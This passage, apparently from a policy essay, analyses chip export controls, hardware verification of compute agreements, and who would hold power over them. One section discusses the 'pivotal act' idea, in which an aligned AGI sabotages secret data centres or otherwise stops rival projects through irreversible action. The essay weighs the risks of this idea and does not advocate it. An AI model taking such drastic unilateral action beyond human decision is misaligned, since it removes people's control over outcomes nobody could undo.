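Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only provided proof of compliance than if they enforced the restrictions themselves. If one state secretly learned to disable the restrictions in its own chips, its rivals' chips would still obey them, and the cheater could build up a lead. When chips only provide proof, the rivals can respond as soon as they detect cheating. The drawback is that everyone then has unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race. Hardware rules are attractive because they are hard to abandon, but for the same reason, a state that remains bound after a rival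 escapes may be worse off than one with no agreement.

A fixed compute limit also becomes weaker as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations allows three times as much useful training each year as it did the year before. Lowering the limit would require every approver's signature, so the government least worried about AI would decide how fast it fell. Hardware could keep the same limit in force through several changes of government, even as it restricted useful training less and less.

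### Controls as a way to buy time

Someone who wants controls only to gain time can accept that they will end, but needs to know how long a delay they produce. Suppose controls leave a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the developer could match the leader's present model in 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3) without more compute. At sixfold the delay is 1.3 years, and at tenfold it is one year. If the developer also doubles its compute every year, the delays shrink to between nine and 16 months.

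These figures do not account for the possibility that less compute also slows the search for better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight caps would slow that search dramatically. The evidence that many methods pay off mainly at large scale suggests a somewhat longer delay. Automation could shorten the delay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress in methods and quickly reduce the compute needed for a given model.

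A delay of a year or two could be enough to improve tests for deceptive models, protect weights from theft, and fix security flaws in hospitals and power grids before more groups can exploit them. Export controls delay foreign developers, but they don't require anyone at home to do this work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a leading AI company divides its compute between serving customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. A company with 100,000 chips that moves a tenth of them to safety gives up the paid work or capability research those 10,000 chips could have done. Without a legal duty or a public subsidy, it has little commercial reason to do so, and its competitors can take advantage if it does.

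The chip bills before Congress in December 2026 mainly concern who may obtain chips. To serve this strategy well, they would need a companion measure that required or funded safety work while the American lead lasted. Executives could drop a voluntary commitment to such work in a single budget meeting, even if export policy stayed the same.

With this answer, even partial success helps. An 18-month ban that delays a rival by only ten months still gains ten months, whereas a treaty that collapses after 18 months may leave the race faster than before. But when the delay ends, someone will still need good defences, an agreement, or a way to stop dangerous projects.

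### Using aligned AI to stop unsafe projects

The fourth answer is that the first developer with aligned AGI would have to use it to stop others from building AGI of their own. AI safety researchers sometimes call this a "pivotal act". If the compute needed for training keeps falling, so many groups will eventually be able to build AGI that no treaty can include them all and no chip rule can reach them. At least one of them will probably take too many risks, and one uncontrolled system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

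Such an intervention might mean finding secret data centres, sabotaging their software or building defences strong enough that an unsafe AI could do little damage. This plan does not depend on every government staying cautious for decades, but it requires one government or company to have extraordinary power and use it well.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run a single AGI project, without recommending that it do so. Hastings-Woodhouse says the project's leaders would need a plan for using a decisive advantage without resorting to violence, taking away adversaries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. She thinks this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy. She also thinks the project should assess how hard alignment is and be ready to stop.

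Alignment is the largest uncertainty, because developers would be trusting a new system with actions that nobody could undo. They would also need enough of a lead to test the system, and controls on chips are one of the few ways to provide that lead. If the controls fail early, the careful project may not be the first to build such a system, so the fourth answer depends on politics more than it seems to.

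Other governments would also anticipate the plan. Aarne and Petrie warn that a militarily strong state that is falling behind in AI may be tempted to act while it still can. The Chinese government would have no easy way to distinguish an American project to stop unsafe AGI anywhere in the world from one to dominate China.

A weaker version is easier to defend. Governments could use aligned AI to repair software, look for hidden clusters in satellite images and check inspection data, but people would decide whether to act. This would make agreements easier to enforce, and an AI mistake would do much less harm. It would not stop a determined state that refused to cooperate, which is what supporters of the stronger version worry about most.

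### Whether technical means replace political will

We can test the strong claim for hardware by imagining a president who wants to let Chinese companies have advanced chips again. Location checks and expiring licences from an American agency wouldn't stop him, because they only carry out his own government's decisions. He would face a real obstacle only if the chips were bound by rules that other states also had to sign, and even then he could order new chips without them.

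That last arrangement does replace political will for a time. A government that had lost interest would have to take visible and expensive steps to escape the controls, whereas today it can just stop enforcing them. But being hard to escape also makes the arrangement hard to adopt, because Congress would have to let foreign governments, perhaps including China's, veto changes to the rules in American data centres. A government willing to accept that would already be strongly committed to controlling AI, and Aarne and Petrie do not expect governments to adopt anything like their proposal until major governments are convinced that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

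The weaker claim, that technical means make political will easier to exercise, has much better support. If a chip can prove its location, an inspector doesn't have to travel to check it. If chips could prove they weren't used in a large training run, without revealing what they were used for, a state could answer a rival's question about a military site without admitting foreign inspectors. States often refuse arms inspections because they would expose too much, so this could make some agreements possible that would otherwise fail. Governments would still have to decide whether to act if the chips stopped providing proof.

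Political will is most useful before governments need the controls, because secure chips take years to design and deploy widely. A government that waits for a frightening incident may have plenty of support for strict rules but no hardware to enforce them. It would then have to rely on inspections, electricity records and switching machines off. It makes sense to pay for research on secure chips now, even without agreement on how to use the results.

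### Who would hold the power

Strong technical control could also make a few people dangerously powerful, since whoever signs the chips' operating licences could use that power against political opponents. A government that controlled most of its country's AI could become harder to remove, especially if the army relied on the same systems. Aarne and Petrie suggest that whoever controlled a largely AI-based military would in practice control the country.

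They propose several protections, which would help. Enforcement would apply only to specialised AI chips, not to personal devices, and several states would have to agree to any new rule. Under the looser agreement, owners would know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. Chips might also always allow small computations, so that nobody could ban every small model, but the authors say this guarantee would be very hard to build into the first versions.

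Adding more approvers would make it harder for one government to abuse the system, but it would also slow the response to a new danger. If a large majority could change the rules, it might use that power to slow down the chips that one country depended on. Major states would therefore insist on a veto. Countries without one would have to accept rules they could not block, though Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a single key.

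At home, the danger would be greatest in a centralised AGI project. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct the supply of materials for national defence, might allow the government to monopolise the compute needed for frontier training, though lawyers disagree. She recommends separate auditors, a plan for responding to an attempted power grab inside the project, and a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block major decisions. Congress would need to create the board before the project had a decisive advantage, because the project's leaders might be able to ignore a board created later.

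Control over exported chips carries less of this risk when it consists of proof and inspection. The power to switch chips off is harder to justify, though less so for the largest clusters, where the danger is greatest and the fewest people are affected. As compute needs fall, governments will want to extend that power to smaller and smaller clusters, and so to many more companies and universities. A limit on which clusters it covers would be easier to agree on before governments have the power than after.
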